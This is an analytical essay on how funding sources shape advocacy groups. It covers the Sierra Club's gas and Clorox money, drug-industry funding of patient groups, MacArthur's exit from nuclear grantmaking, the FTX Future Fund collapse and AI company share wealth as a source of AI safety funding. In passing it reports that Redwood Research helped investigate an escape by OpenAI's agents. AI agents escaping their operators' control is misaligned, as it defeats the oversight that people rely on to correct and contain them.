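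AI safety funders also use the approach Bartley saw in forestry, as Coefficient is doing with Resolution. Astralis Foundation's request for proposals on countries other than the United States and China resembles the Garland Fund's decision to choose its own projects. These funders may have chosen well. But groups that began with a funder's money had no earlier agenda for the funder to change, so Francis's before-and-after comparison won't work for them.

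It is also not obvious which direction counts as moderate, because a funder can be radical about the problem but cautious about methods. Coefficient supports research that AI companies can use and policy work that governments might adopt, which sounds like the environmental foundations' preference for experts over protesters. But it took the idea of an AI catastrophe seriously when most foundations would have considered it eccentric.

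### Telling selection from influence

A funder whose grantees all agree with it may have changed their minds, or may have picked groups that already agreed. The best way to tell would be to compare groups that barely won a grant with groups that barely missed one, as Andreoni, Payne and Smith did with British lottery grants. Researchers would classify each group's work before and after the decision. If the winners and losers did similar work beforehand, and the winners then moved closer to the funder's interests than the losers did, the grant probably caused the change. If the winners already differed from the losers and neither changed afterwards, the funder was selecting groups that already agreed with it.

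The comparison would require Coefficient to let researchers see rejected applications and its staff's ratings of them. There might still be too few AI safety groups near the funding cutoff for a clear result. The comparison would also miss Coefficient's influence on groups that change their plans before applying. If funded and rejected groups had both written their proposals to please Coefficient, they would look alike even if its influence on them was strong.

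Private documents could help with that. The letters between Ernst and White, for example, record what happened before there was a final proposal. For AI safety groups, the equivalent would be early drafts, minutes of strategy meetings and the projects that staff considered but never submitted. An anonymous survey could also ask staff what they would work on if they had the same budget with no conditions and no need to reapply. They might exaggerate their independence, though, or blame a funder for ideas they would have dropped anyway.

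Changes in funding offer another test. If a group receives a large unrestricted gift from a new donor and soon starts work that its old funder had declined to support, its earlier priorities were probably not entirely its own. If it continues the same work, the old funder more likely chose it because they already shared priorities, although years of grants may also have left it with staff who can't easily do other work. The new money expected from AI companies' founders and employees could provide many such cases, but only if some of it is unrestricted.

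## Does broad funding keep a movement independent of the industry it criticises?

A company that funds its critics stands to gain or lose money from what they say, whereas a foundation that steers a movement may only have a different idea of how to win. Having many supporters doesn't always stop a group from taking company money. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group with more than a million members and supporters, took it, even though people who favour small donors argue that a group with thousands of supporters doesn't need company money and that its supporters wouldn't tolerate it.

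### Company gifts and public comments

Before a US federal agency changes a rule, it must usually publish the proposal, accept comments from anyone for a month or two, and consider them. Officials expect companies to argue for their own profits, so they may trust a company's claim more if a charity with no obvious stake agrees. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (*Hall of Mirrors*, 2021) tested whether companies' gifts to charities distort this process. They collected 981,232 comments organisations posted between 2003 and 2016 and compared them with tax records of grants from large companies' foundations.

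A drug company is likely both to support health charities and to comment on health rules, so a simple link between gifts and comments would prove little. The researchers instead compared each company-nonprofit pair across years. In an average year, the chance that a pair commented on the same rule was 0.175%. It was 76% higher, at about 0.31%, if the company had given to the nonprofit that year or the year before. The increase was still 46% after they allowed for either side being unusually active that year. Gifts made the year after a comment were not linked to commenting on the same rule, so companies don't seem to have been rewarding nonprofits for past help.

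After a gift, a pair's comments were also more alike than usual, by 6.1% of a standard deviation on a measure that compares the words in two documents and gives more weight to rare ones. That is a small change, and the statistical evidence for it is much weaker than for the 76%. But agencies seem to have responded when a company and its recent grantee both commented. In those cases, the agency's explanation of the final rule was closer to what the company had written.

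In 2010, for example, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which tries to make housing and credit affordable for poorer families. The next year, both told a regulator that a proposed mortgage rule would shut borrowers out by requiring large down payments. Bertrand and colleagues don't accuse either of deception, and an affordable housing group could easily have reached that view on its own.

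The results fit two explanations. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may fund nonprofits that already agree with them, which helps those nonprofits speak up. The second is more innocent, but it can still mislead a regulator. Suppose ten nonprofits are split evenly over a rule and none can afford to comment. If a company funds the five on its side, the regulator receives five comments in the company's favour and none against, even though no nonprofit has changed its view.

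The study probably misses some of the most sensitive gifts. Tax records show grants of more than $5,000 from company foundations, but researchers can't trace money that companies give directly or large gifts from their executives. Bertrand and colleagues expect companies to use those routes when they most want to hide their influence. But most company giving is probably not political. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, an earlier paper by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), estimates that politics may motivate 6.3% of it, an amount equal to 35% of what the companies spend on federal lobbying.

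### Patient groups and drug companies

Patient groups speak for people with a particular illness. Many take money from the companies that sell the treatments, so funded groups can be compared with unfunded ones. *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 26 studies, mostly from the United States and Europe. The share of groups with industry funding ranged from 20% to 83%, depending on the country, the illness and how researchers looked for the money.

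Only four of the studies examined whether funded groups took different positions, and three of those compared them with unfunded groups.

| | Funded by industry | Not funded |
|---|---|---|
| Supported a larger role for drug companies in informing European patients | 6 of 6 groups | 0 of 5 groups |
| Supported American guidelines to reduce harm from opioid painkillers | 4 of 9 groups | 15 of 17 groups |
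| Possible harms of breast screening listed on their websites, out of 17 | 3.7 on average | 10 on average |

If funding made no difference, a gap as large as the one over opioids would appear only about 3% of the time. The gap over breast screening could more easily have arisen by chance. In the European study, the same groups barely differed on two related questions about drug advertising. Fabbri and colleagues rate all this evidence as very low quality, and point out that companies may have chosen to fund groups that already agreed with them. Some patient groups have also fought the industry, and HIV groups helped force down the price of AIDS drugs.

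According to a newer review, *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, most patient groups don't depend financially on company money, although a few rely on it heavily. But even a small gift can make a group reluctant to offend the giver, especially if the group hopes for a larger one.

### The Sierra Club, Clorox and Chesapeake

The Sierra Club is a good test of what members can do, because they elect its national board and local chapter leaders. Between 2007 and 2010 it received more than $26 million in gifts from people and firms connected with Chesapeake Energy, a natural gas company, according to the Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, an account by its former director Michael Brune. Time's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* revealed in 2012 that most of the money came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon, and helped pay for a campaign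 against coal, which competes with gas. The Club kept the gifts anonymous, so ordinary members had no chance to object.

They did object to a much smaller deal. In December 2007 the board agreed to let the bleach maker Clorox put the Club's logo on Green Works, a new range of plant-based cleaners, in return for part of the proceeds. The Club's corporate relations committee had reviewed and rejected the proposal, according to Club member Peter Montague, whom Farsetta quotes on the watchdog site PR Watch. Grist's *The Clorox debacle continues* criticised the Club's leaders for deflecting members' requests to see the contract after the deal became public. Clorox's *Green Works® Natural Cleaners and Sierra Club® Celebrate Two-Year Anniversary* (2010) puts the payments at $645,000 for 2009 and just over $1.1 million for the first two years.

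The Sierra Club's Florida chapter, which had 35,000 members, denounced the partnership with Clorox in January 2008. In March the national board suspended the chapter for four years and removed its 27 elected leaders. Some of them said the board was punishing them for opposing Clorox and for other disagreements. The board's chair blamed years of infighting, and said the investigation had begun in 2006, before the Club discussed the partnership. For *Trouble in paradise*, Grist also interviewed James Lane, a New York member who opposed the deal and had once fought the Club in court over the suspension of his own group. He didn't find the claim of retaliation credible either, so the case for it is weak. In May all six leaders of a group in northern Michigan resigned over the deal, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sierra Club feeling heat over Clorox partnership*.

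The dispute over gas took longer. Fracking releases gas by forcing water and chemicals into rock, and people living near the wells worried about their drinking water. In October 2009 the Club's New York chapter passed a resolution calling for a ban. National leaders, who were promoting gas as a "bridge" from coal to renewable energy, replied that this went against Club policy. Burger (2012), one of the chapter's campaigners, recalls in *Fracking* that members who met a national vice-president and staff were told not to mention the resolution in public. Also in 2009, Carl Pope, then the Club's director, travelled with McClendon to promote gas over coal.

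Brune replaced Pope in March 2010 and within two days called a meeting with members from New York and Pennsylvania. In August, Brune advised the board to stop taking the gas industry's money, and it agreed. The Club turned down another $30 million, equal to a quarter of its yearly budget, that Brune says the donors had promised verbally, and it had to cut staff. Chesapeake says both sides agreed to end the funding. Pope remained chairman until late 2011, when he left amid discontent that NPTimes' *Sierra Club Chairman Carl Pope Resigns* (2011) partly links to the Clorox deal.

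The Club didn't tell its members about the gas money until February 2012, about eighteen months after giving it up. CounterPunch's *The Sierra Club Took Millions From Fracking Industry* (2012) accuses it of still trying to mislead them two days before *Time* published the story. Burger writes that many members had suspected something of the kind and were relieved to have it confirmed.

A broad membership didn't prevent either deal. Members reacted within months to the $1.1 million deal, which was advertised on bottles of cleaner, but they could do nothing about the gas money, which was secret and more than twenty times as large. The Club didn't need the gas money to survive. If $30 million was a quarter of its budget, the $26 million was only about 6% of its spending over those years. Members helped end the relationship, because local volunteers had spent about ten months telling the national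 leaders about fracking, but it also took a new director who came from the more confrontational Rainforest Action Network.

It is less clear that the money changed the Club's position. Brune says the gifts had no strings attached. By his account, the board decided around the time the gifts began that gas might be needed, so the timing doesn't settle the question. But other prominent environmentalists held the same view, and in September 2010, after the funding had ended, the board's chair still called gas a "flawed but necessary transition fuel". The Club would probably have supported gas without McClendon's money. The gifts may still have made national leaders slower to listen to concerns from New York, but no document from the time shows this.

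Pope defended his approach to fundraising when he left, telling the Los Angeles Times that he and the board had accepted "some loss of flexibility for some increase in clout" (*Sierra Club leader departs amid discontent over group's direction*). The Club became independent of the gas industry but continued to depend on very large gifts from rich donors. In July 2011, Michael Bloomberg's foundation announced $50 million for the Club's campaign against coal, nearly twice what the gas donors had given.

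### Greenpeace and the pipeline

Greenpeace takes no money from companies, so they can't quiet it by threatening to cancel a grant, but they can still sue it. Energy Transfer, which developed the Dakota Access oil pipeline, took three Greenpeace organisations to court over protests against the pipeline in North Dakota in 2016 and 2017. In March 2025 a jury found that Greenpeace had incited illegal acts and published false statements that damaged the company's reputation. The jury awarded the company about $667 million, which Judge James Gion later cut to $345 million, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026).

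Greenpeace asked for a new trial. It argued that many local people had bad memories of the protests or depended on the energy industry, and that Judge Gion had made serious legal errors. Gion refused on 2 November 2026, noting that every juror had sworn to be impartial and leaving the alleged legal errors to the appeal court. Greenpeace (2026) said the same day that it would appeal. The case will go to the North Dakota Supreme Court.

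Greenpeace calls the case a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to silence critics by imposing heavy legal costs on them. Greenpeace International has sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands on those grounds and won a preliminary ruling in Amsterdam in June 2026. *Greenpeace’s Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (Drugmand, 2026) describes the American judgment as a continuing threat to that case. In August Gion ordered the group to withdraw any claim in the Dutch court that the North Dakota lawsuit had no legal foundation, and barred it from seeking money there to offset the verdict. Energy Transfer says the jury held Greenpeace responsible for harm it caused.

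The $345 million is well over twice Greenpeace International's 2025 income, and about $115 for each of the network's 3 million donors. Most of the national organisations, including the large German one, are separate and weren't defendants. But some supporters may hesitate to give to the three defendants if they think the money will go to a pipeline company, while others may give more because they are angry.

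Energy Transfer could have sued a group with a single rich patron just as easily, so Greenpeace's refusal of company money didn't cause the lawsuit. But a group with sponsors in the oil industry would probably have avoided the protests. Small donors left Greenpeace free to confront a pipeline company, and Greenpeace must now defend its actions in court.

### Money from AI company shares

In AI safety, the industry may soon become the largest source of money for its critics. Some of this money comes directly from companies, whose managers decide how to use it. TNW reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits. Neither commitment mainly funds Anthropic's critics, but a nonprofit with an Anthropic fellow on its staff might hesitate to criticise the company.

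Foundations can also hold company shares. The OpenAI Foundation already does, and Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). That 5% was worth about $75 billion at Anthropic's IPO in November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A foundation's board can disagree with the company's managers, but the foundation has more to give away when the company does well.

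Founders and employees make personal gifts and choose the recipients themselves. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026), but have promised no fixed percentage of it. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares, so some of the money behind a personal gift comes from Anthropic.

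The best-known forecast of this giving is Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year, made in May 2026, before the share sale. She assumes that the new donors give away 10% of their $370 billion each year. She notes that the yearly sum could approach $100 billion if share prices doubled and donors gave faster. Doubling alone would bring it to $74 billion, so donors would also have to give about 13.5% a year rather than 10%. If prices halved and donors still gave 10%, the sum would fall to $18.5 billion.

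Most of this money will probably go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But if 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.85 billion a year, as much as Manifund expects the whole field to receive in 2026.

The field's largest existing donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also have a connection to Anthropic. Moskovitz, whose fortune has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They haven't named the nonprofit. The transfer removes their private gain, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when their price rises.

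### The case for worrying about it

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the value of the companies it examines. If AI shares fell sharply, money for safety research could shrink just when people had more reason to want it. Donors might also avoid research that could make the shares fall. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of one company's shares, gives away 10% of its assets a year, and spends $1 million on a study that finds a dangerous flaw in the company's models. If the shares drop 2%, the foundation loses $200 million, and its grants for the year fall by $20 million. Even honest staff may prefer to fund other studies as a result.

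Research that embarrasses one AI company could also help another. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the escape of OpenAI's agents, had a large grant from Coefficient. Coefficient's main donors had been early investors in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. They had given up the shares by then, and OpenAI itself had chosen Redwood, so there is no good reason to distrust the findings. But a less careful donor could fund honest research into every AI company except the one it held shares in.

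Anthropic's own governance raises similar doubts. A trust set up to protect the company's mission can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but the founders and voting shareholders can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a risky model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, responded to such concerns on the day of the share sale by promising to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe. People who could lose a fortune if a model is delayed are probably less likely to fund a campaign for delay, though some may still do so.

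### The replies

Defenders of this money say that many of its holders care more about safety than about their wealth. As doctoral students, Amodei and another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, were already discussing which charities do the most good. Promising to give away 80% of one's shares also reduces the personal reward for protecting their price, but it doesn't remove the wish to have more to give. Someone who plans to spend every dollar on preventing disaster could sincerely believe that a higher share price makes the world safer.

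They also point out that employees who donate are not acting on the company's behalf. Thousands of employees will have different opinions, and some may support groups that criticise their employer. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". A charity that receives money from fifty employees, each with their own view of AI, is much better placed to stay independent than one that depends on a grant from the company's managers.

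The Sierra Club's experience weakens the distinction between money from a company and money from the people who work there. Most of the Club's gas money came from McClendon personally, and in 2010 it decided that it couldn't take money from gas companies or from people in the industry. Anthropic's employees may be more independent than a chief executive, particularly after they have sold their shares or left. But those who still hold shares have a common interest in the share price, however much they disagree about everything else. Fifty employees who give equally count as fifty in an effective number of funders, even though they may all stop giving at once if the share price collapses.

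### Gift policies, caps and disclosure

The Sierra Club responded by rewriting its rules and refusing money from all fossil fuel companies and their executives. Its current policy, published ten years later, requires staff to screen gifts (Sierra Club, 2020). The Sierra Club Foundation (2022) won't accept oil, gas or mineral interests, and if it inherits any, it sells them as quickly as possible. The Sierra Club Canada Foundation (2021) has a review form for corporate gifts and reserves the right to return them.

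If AI safety groups copied the ban on executives' money, they would have to turn away some of the richest people who want to fund their work. A group could instead accept shares and sell them immediately, so that its savings didn't depend on the company it studied, though the donor's interests would stay the same. Either rule needs someone with the power to enforce it. If Montague's account is right, the Club had a committee for judging company deals in 2007, and the board went ahead with the Clorox deal against the committee's advice.

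Many patient groups have no policy on company sponsorship. Across ten studies that Fabbri and colleagues reviewed, the proportion of groups with one ranged from 2% to 64%, and it was below 10% in six of the studies.

Some groups limit how much they take from one source, as GiveWell does with its 20% cap on Coefficient and Good Ventures. A cap ensures that a group can survive losing a donor, but it may not stop a harmful gift. The Sierra Club's gas money was about 6% of its spending, so a 20% cap would have allowed all of it. Such a cap would also do little to protect an AI safety group with ten donors who each supplied 10% of its budget from Anthropic shares. That group would need to cap the total from all donors whose wealth depends on the same company.

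Disclosure would have made more difference to the Sierra Club, since its members objected so quickly to the deal they knew about. Few groups volunteer this information. Fabbri and colleagues found that only 27% of industry-funded patient groups mentioned the funding on their websites, although those figures are from 2012 or earlier. Disclosure requirements seem to make a large difference. At meetings of the Food and Drug Administration, which expects speakers to declare industry funding, 20 of 22 funded patient groups did so. When the Centers for Disease Control consulted on its opioid guidelines, none of the nine funded groups disclosed their funding.

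The BMJ's *Strategies needed to prevent biases that could favour corporate interests* (2020) reports that an editorial published with the review concluded that voluntary disclosure was failing and that governments should make it compulsory. A similar rule for groups that advise governments on AI would have to require disclosure of personal gifts from company founders and employees, and of whether those donors still held company shares. A rule that covered only gifts from companies would have missed most of what McClendon gave.

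## Which money lasts when attention or a donor moves on?

The Sierra Club chose to give up the gas industry's money, but groups seldom choose when they lose funding. Small donors gradually stop giving as the news turns to other things, while a large funder can remove much of a group's budget with one board decision. The American movement against nuclear weapons has lost money in both ways.

### The Nuclear Freeze

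In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how the idea won over nearly all peace groups, many churches and unions, and most of the public. In June 1982 a million people rallied in New York, and voters in eight states backed freeze referendums, according to AFSC, a Quaker peace organisation that helped start the campaign.

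Local freeze groups raised much of their own money. The national office relied on foundation grants, wealthy donors and mail appeals, and SANE, an older group that joined the campaign, canvassed door to door. A history published by Macmillan dates the movement's decline from the November 1982 elections, and some of the largest donors arrived after that. The MacArthur Foundation set up its peace and security programme in 1984, and Joan Kroc, heiress to the McDonald's fortune, spent millions on disarmament advocacy in 1985, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant*.

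Membership held up longer than attention did. SANE reached its high of 100,000 members in 1984, according to EBSCO. It merged with the Freeze in 1987, and *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy* puts the new organisation's membership at 170,000. A couple of years later, a radio host said it had over 180,000 members, in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Focus 580; Nuclear Weapons Freeze*. These totals may be too high, since a membership list can include people who stopped paying some time ago.

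Smaller peace groups were already disappearing. A national directory listed 8,800 of them in 1986 and 7,700 a year later, a fall of about 12%. For *American Peace Movement Organizations* (1994), Colwell and Bond surveyed groups from the 1987 directory in 1988, then returned in 1992 to those that had replied. They treated groups with budgets of at least $30,000 separately from the rest.

| Median peace group | 1988 | 1992 |
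|---|---|---|
| Larger groups: members | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Larger groups: yearly spending | $85,000 | $110,700 |
| Smaller groups: members | 63 | 45 |
| Smaller groups: yearly spending | $6,250 | $2,800 |

Prices rose by about 19% over those four years, so the typical small group's spending fell by more than 60% in real terms. The larger groups lost a third of their members but spent slightly more. They may have found other money, or the poorest of them may have closed and dropped out of the figures. More than 400 groups answered the first survey and fewer than 250 answered the second. The Cold War also ended between the two surveys, which gave donors a stronger reason to stop giving than loss of interest.

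Mail appeals could outlast the campaign they were meant to pay for. *Hiroshima hustle* reports that two political action committees belonging to Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman who championed the nuclear freeze, raised $1.7 million from 50,000 people in four years, an average of $34 each. Washington Monthly reported that the fundraising continued after the freeze faded as an issue in mid-1983. One of the committees spent 3% of its income on candidates in the 1983–84 election cycle, and in the next cycle it had spent $250 on them after raising $270,000. Finding donors by post is expensive, so a new committee would have had little left for candidates at first. But the share spent on candidates should have grown as the committee built up a list of proven donors, and it shrank instead.

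The movement may also have lost supporters because it was getting some of what it wanted. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* cites a poll in which support for higher military spending fell from 61% in 1981 to 16% in 1985, and President Reagan returned to arms talks. A donor who stopped giving in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, may still have cared about the issue. But the remaining weapons still needed watching, and few people were paying for that. The Freeze's successor, Peace Action, had revenue of about $1 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Peace Action*, though its local affiliates raise money of their own.

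### Komen and Planned Parenthood

Small donors can also leave all at once. At the end of January 2012, news broke that Komen, the breast cancer charity, would stop giving Planned Parenthood grants for breast examinations. The grants had totalled about $680,000 the year before. Komen said a new rule barred it from funding organisations under investigation, and a Republican congressman was investigating Planned Parenthood at the time. Many supporters thought Komen was giving in to opponents of abortion.

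Komen reversed the decision within three days, but by then Planned Parenthood had raised about $3 million from people angry about it. The reversal didn't bring Komen's own donors back. Its income from donations, sponsorship and race entry fees fell 22%, from about $348 million in the year to March 2012 to $270 million the next year. That $78 million drop was about 115 times what Komen had been giving Planned Parenthood.

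Komen's donors held it to account in a way that Jordan and Maloney thought supporters of large campaign groups could not. The donors had no vote, but they changed its policy faster than most elected boards could have. Their pressure was also imprecise. The reversal gave people who had welcomed the original decision a reason to leave too, and Komen had less to spend on screening and research, which neither side had asked for.

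The dispute may not explain the whole fall. When Komen cancelled half of its three-day fundraising walks in 2013, it said the number of walkers had been dropping for four years. But that drop alone is unlikely to explain a 22% fall in a single year.

### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

The MacArthur Foundation made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants from 1984 onwards, worth about $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. In 2015 it adopted a time-limited programme, which it called a Big Bet, in the hope that by 2025 the world would stop producing material for nuclear weapons and get rid of existing stocks.

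A review found no clear path to that goal, and in February 2021 the foundation emailed its grantees to say it was winding the programme down, as Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* recounts. It spent a final $30 million over three years and stopped at the end of 2023. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked why the board hadn't picked a more achievable goal instead. Staff changes may be part of the reason, since a new president had arrived in 2019 and Emma Belcher, who ran the nuclear programme, had left in 2020 to lead another funder.

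MacArthur closed this Big Bet earlier than it had planned, and grantees told Inside Philanthropy that they hadn't expected it. All of the foundation's Big Bets had end dates, and John Palfrey, its new president, rightly argued that a foundation that never ends programmes can never start any.

By its own estimate, MacArthur supplied about 45% of philanthropic funding for nuclear work. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, puts its giving at about $15 million of $47 million a year, or 32%. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger* puts its share at nearly 60% for a single year. All three could be right, because the total kept changing. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists yearly totals from a database of peace and security grants. The last column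 shows what share of each year's total a steady $15 million would have been.

| Year | All nuclear grants, $ million | $15 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 | 33% |
| 2017 | 72.9 | 21% |
| 2018 | 83.7 | 18% |
| 2019 | 49.8 | 30% |
| 2020 | 33.5 | 45% |
| 2021 | 27.2 | 55% |

On these figures, funding fell by 60% between 2018 and 2020, before MacArthur had announced anything. But the 2018 peak is doubtful. Carnegie Corporation, another large funder in the field, cites an index that shows only $37 million for nuclear issues that year. If that is right, the fall by 2020 was closer to 9%. The two totals may differ in how they count multi-year grants.

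The number of funders had been falling for decades. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a former MacArthur vice president's count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Ford Foundation and others left in the following decade, so MacArthur had become indispensable partly because it stayed.

Estimates of the funding gap left by MacArthur's exit vary with what they count. Toma, who has long experience of coordinating peace and security funders, expected a shortfall of about $5 million a year after 2023, which is MacArthur's $15 million minus the $10 million a year that Longview Philanthropy planned to give. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* had earlier roughly estimated the gap at over $7 million. *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* says that the exit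 cut annual funding from $50 million to $30 million. That looks like the drop between 2019 and 2020, when MacArthur was still paying, so the exit can't have caused most of it.

New money could fill the $5 million gap without reaching the groups that lost funding. The Arms Control Association, with fewer than a dozen staff, got $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur as general support. It drew up a plan to replace the money and appealed to its own supporters. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation depended less on MacArthur and told Inside Philanthropy that it would adjust. Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the exit disruptive but was grateful for three years' notice.

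The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that during those three years the foundation gave $12.8 million in flexible support to ten organisations that the rest of the field relied on. All ten looked for new money, and nearly half found some. The evaluators called this "good progress", the highest mark on their scale, although most of the ten still doubted they could carry on as before. A few grantees said that the women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave when money ran short.

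The evaluators interviewed grantees while some still hoped that MacArthur would reverse its decision, so their praise for how it handled the exit may be slightly too favourable. The foundation's staff admitted that they should have had a concrete plan from the start for ending the programme and communicated it more clearly.

Toma also thought the exit might do some good. In her view, a funder can keep a weak group on "philanthropic life-support" for years by being its only donor and never giving it enough to succeed. Some groups would do better to merge or close. But she also expected a severe loss of experienced people, and the budget cuts wouldn't necessarily fall on the weakest groups.

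Replacement money came slowly. In April 2025 Carnegie announced a joint fund with Longview, Founders Pledge and others to give $10.2 million over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is $5.1 million a year, which happens to match Toma's estimate of the gap. But some of it may not be new, since Carnegie was already a major funder and Toma had counted on Longview. MacArthur has meanwhile moved on. Its Big Bets, as listed in August 2026, include one on the opportunities of AI and none on nuclear weapons.

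### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety groups have already lost a large funder without notice. Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 to support work on dangers to humanity's long-term future, including AI. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and had committed about $160 million by September. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

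Some groups had hired people or signed leases because they expected grants that never arrived. Groups that had received their money were also at risk, because American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators try to recover payments made before the collapse. The Center for AI Safety had received about $6.5 million, and FTX's administrators went to court for records of how it had used the money. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, decided to return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several related projects, agreed to repay about $27 million.

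Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was the obvious alternative. It invited applications from stranded grantees but also paused most new commitments in the area and then raised its standards, so projects it would have funded a year earlier might no longer qualify. Its own resources had also shrunk, because most of its money came from shares in Facebook's parent company, which lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. Both funders got poorer in the same year, so having grants from both protected a group less than it would have seemed to.

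MacArthur's grantees had three years to prepare for the end of their funding, and a final round of flexible grants. The Future Fund's grantees had one day, and some had to leave their remaining money untouched in case the administrators reclaimed it. A promise of several years' support therefore depends on the donor still having the money. Coefficient's current multi-year commitments to groups such as Redwood Research and Epoch AI protect them well against a change of mind, but less well against a collapse in the donor's fortune.

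### Comparing the two kinds of loss

Suppose a group gets $600,000 of its $1 million income from one foundation, which has a 10% chance of leaving each year. That rate is realistic, because a fall from 75 foundations to 25 in a decade is a net loss of about 10% a year. The foundation has a 59% chance of still funding the group after five years (0.9⁵) and a 35% chance after ten.

A second group gets its $1 million from 20,000 people who give $50 each. Each year it loses 30% of them, or 6,000, and recruits 6,000 replacements, so its income stays the same. At Greenfield's costs of $1.25 per dollar raised from new donors and 20 cents per dollar raised from existing ones, it spends $375,000 on recruitment and $140,000 on renewals. That leaves $485,000 for its work.

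If the first group spends 20 cents to raise each dollar, it has $800,000 a year for its work while the foundation stays and $320,000 after the foundation leaves, assuming nobody replaces it. Allowing for the chance that the foundation leaves, the first group's expected budget is larger than the second group's for about ten years. If it saved the extra $315,000 a year while the foundation stayed, two years' savings would cover the loss for almost 16 months. Concentrated money can therefore be better for a group that builds up reserves, provided its funder allows that, which a restricted grant usually doesn't.

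The second group's steadiness depends on always finding recruits and on donors leaving independently of one another. If each donor has a separate 30% chance of leaving each year, the number who leave will nearly always be within 130 of 6,000. But if they all follow the same news, 25% might leave in nine years out of ten and 75% in the tenth, after a scandal, which still averages 30% a year.

| Small donors over one year | Leave | Join | Remain | Next year's income |
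|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary turnover | 6,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Half as many recruits | 6,000 | 3,000 | 17,000 | $850,000 |
| Scandal, usual recruiting | 15,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 | $550,000 |
| Scandal, no recruits | 15,000 | 0 | 5,000 | $250,000 |

In the worst case, the group with 20,000 donors ends up poorer than the group that lost its main funder, which still has $400,000. The standard deviation of the share of donors who leave rises from about 0.3 percentage points to 15. A group of n equal donors who decide independently would have that standard deviation if √(0.3 × 0.7/n) = 0.15, so n is about 9. The group's income therefore varies about as much as it would with nine independent donors, even though it has 20,000 effective funders when they are counted by share of income.

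Fading attention hurts the group more slowly. If recruitment stayed at 3,000 a year, the group would have about 11,700 donors after five years and would eventually settle at 10,000. It would have time to cut spending without emergency layoffs, much as the larger peace groups had after 1983. If it stopped recruiting, it would lose two-thirds of its donors in three years.

Real scandals are usually milder than the invented one. Komen lost 22% in its worst year, compared with 45% or more in the invented case. But Komen had a very large and varied group of supporters. The supporters of a small cause are more likely to know one another and read the same writers, so they may leave together more quickly. An AI safety campaign with small reserves, like those PauseAI has had, could not wait long for them to return.

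### Does diversified income help?

Charities are often advised to spread their income across several sources. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager tested this advice in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (2019) by combining 296 estimates from 40 studies. Charities with more diversified income were in better financial health, but the link was small. That fits the arguments both for and against diversifying. Having several sources protects a charity if it loses one, but each source needs its own skills and staff, and a charity that tries to pursue them all may do none well.

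It is also unclear whether diversifying makes a charity healthier or whether healthy charities find it easier to attract new kinds of money.

A bigger problem for choosing between small and large donors is that these studies tend to apply the formula behind the effective number of funders to broad types of income, such as donations, government grants, sales and investments, instead of to individual funders. A charity funded by one billionaire and a charity funded by 20,000 small donors both get all their income from donations, so both count as completely undiversified. Hung and Hager's result is therefore little help in predicting which would last longer.

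*How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Fine, 2007) identified 144 American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had grown to at least $50 million a year, and found that most had raised the bulk of their money from a single type of source. The study covered only successes, and plenty of failed charities may have specialised too. Greenpeace shows that a charity can specialise in one type of funding without relying on one donor.

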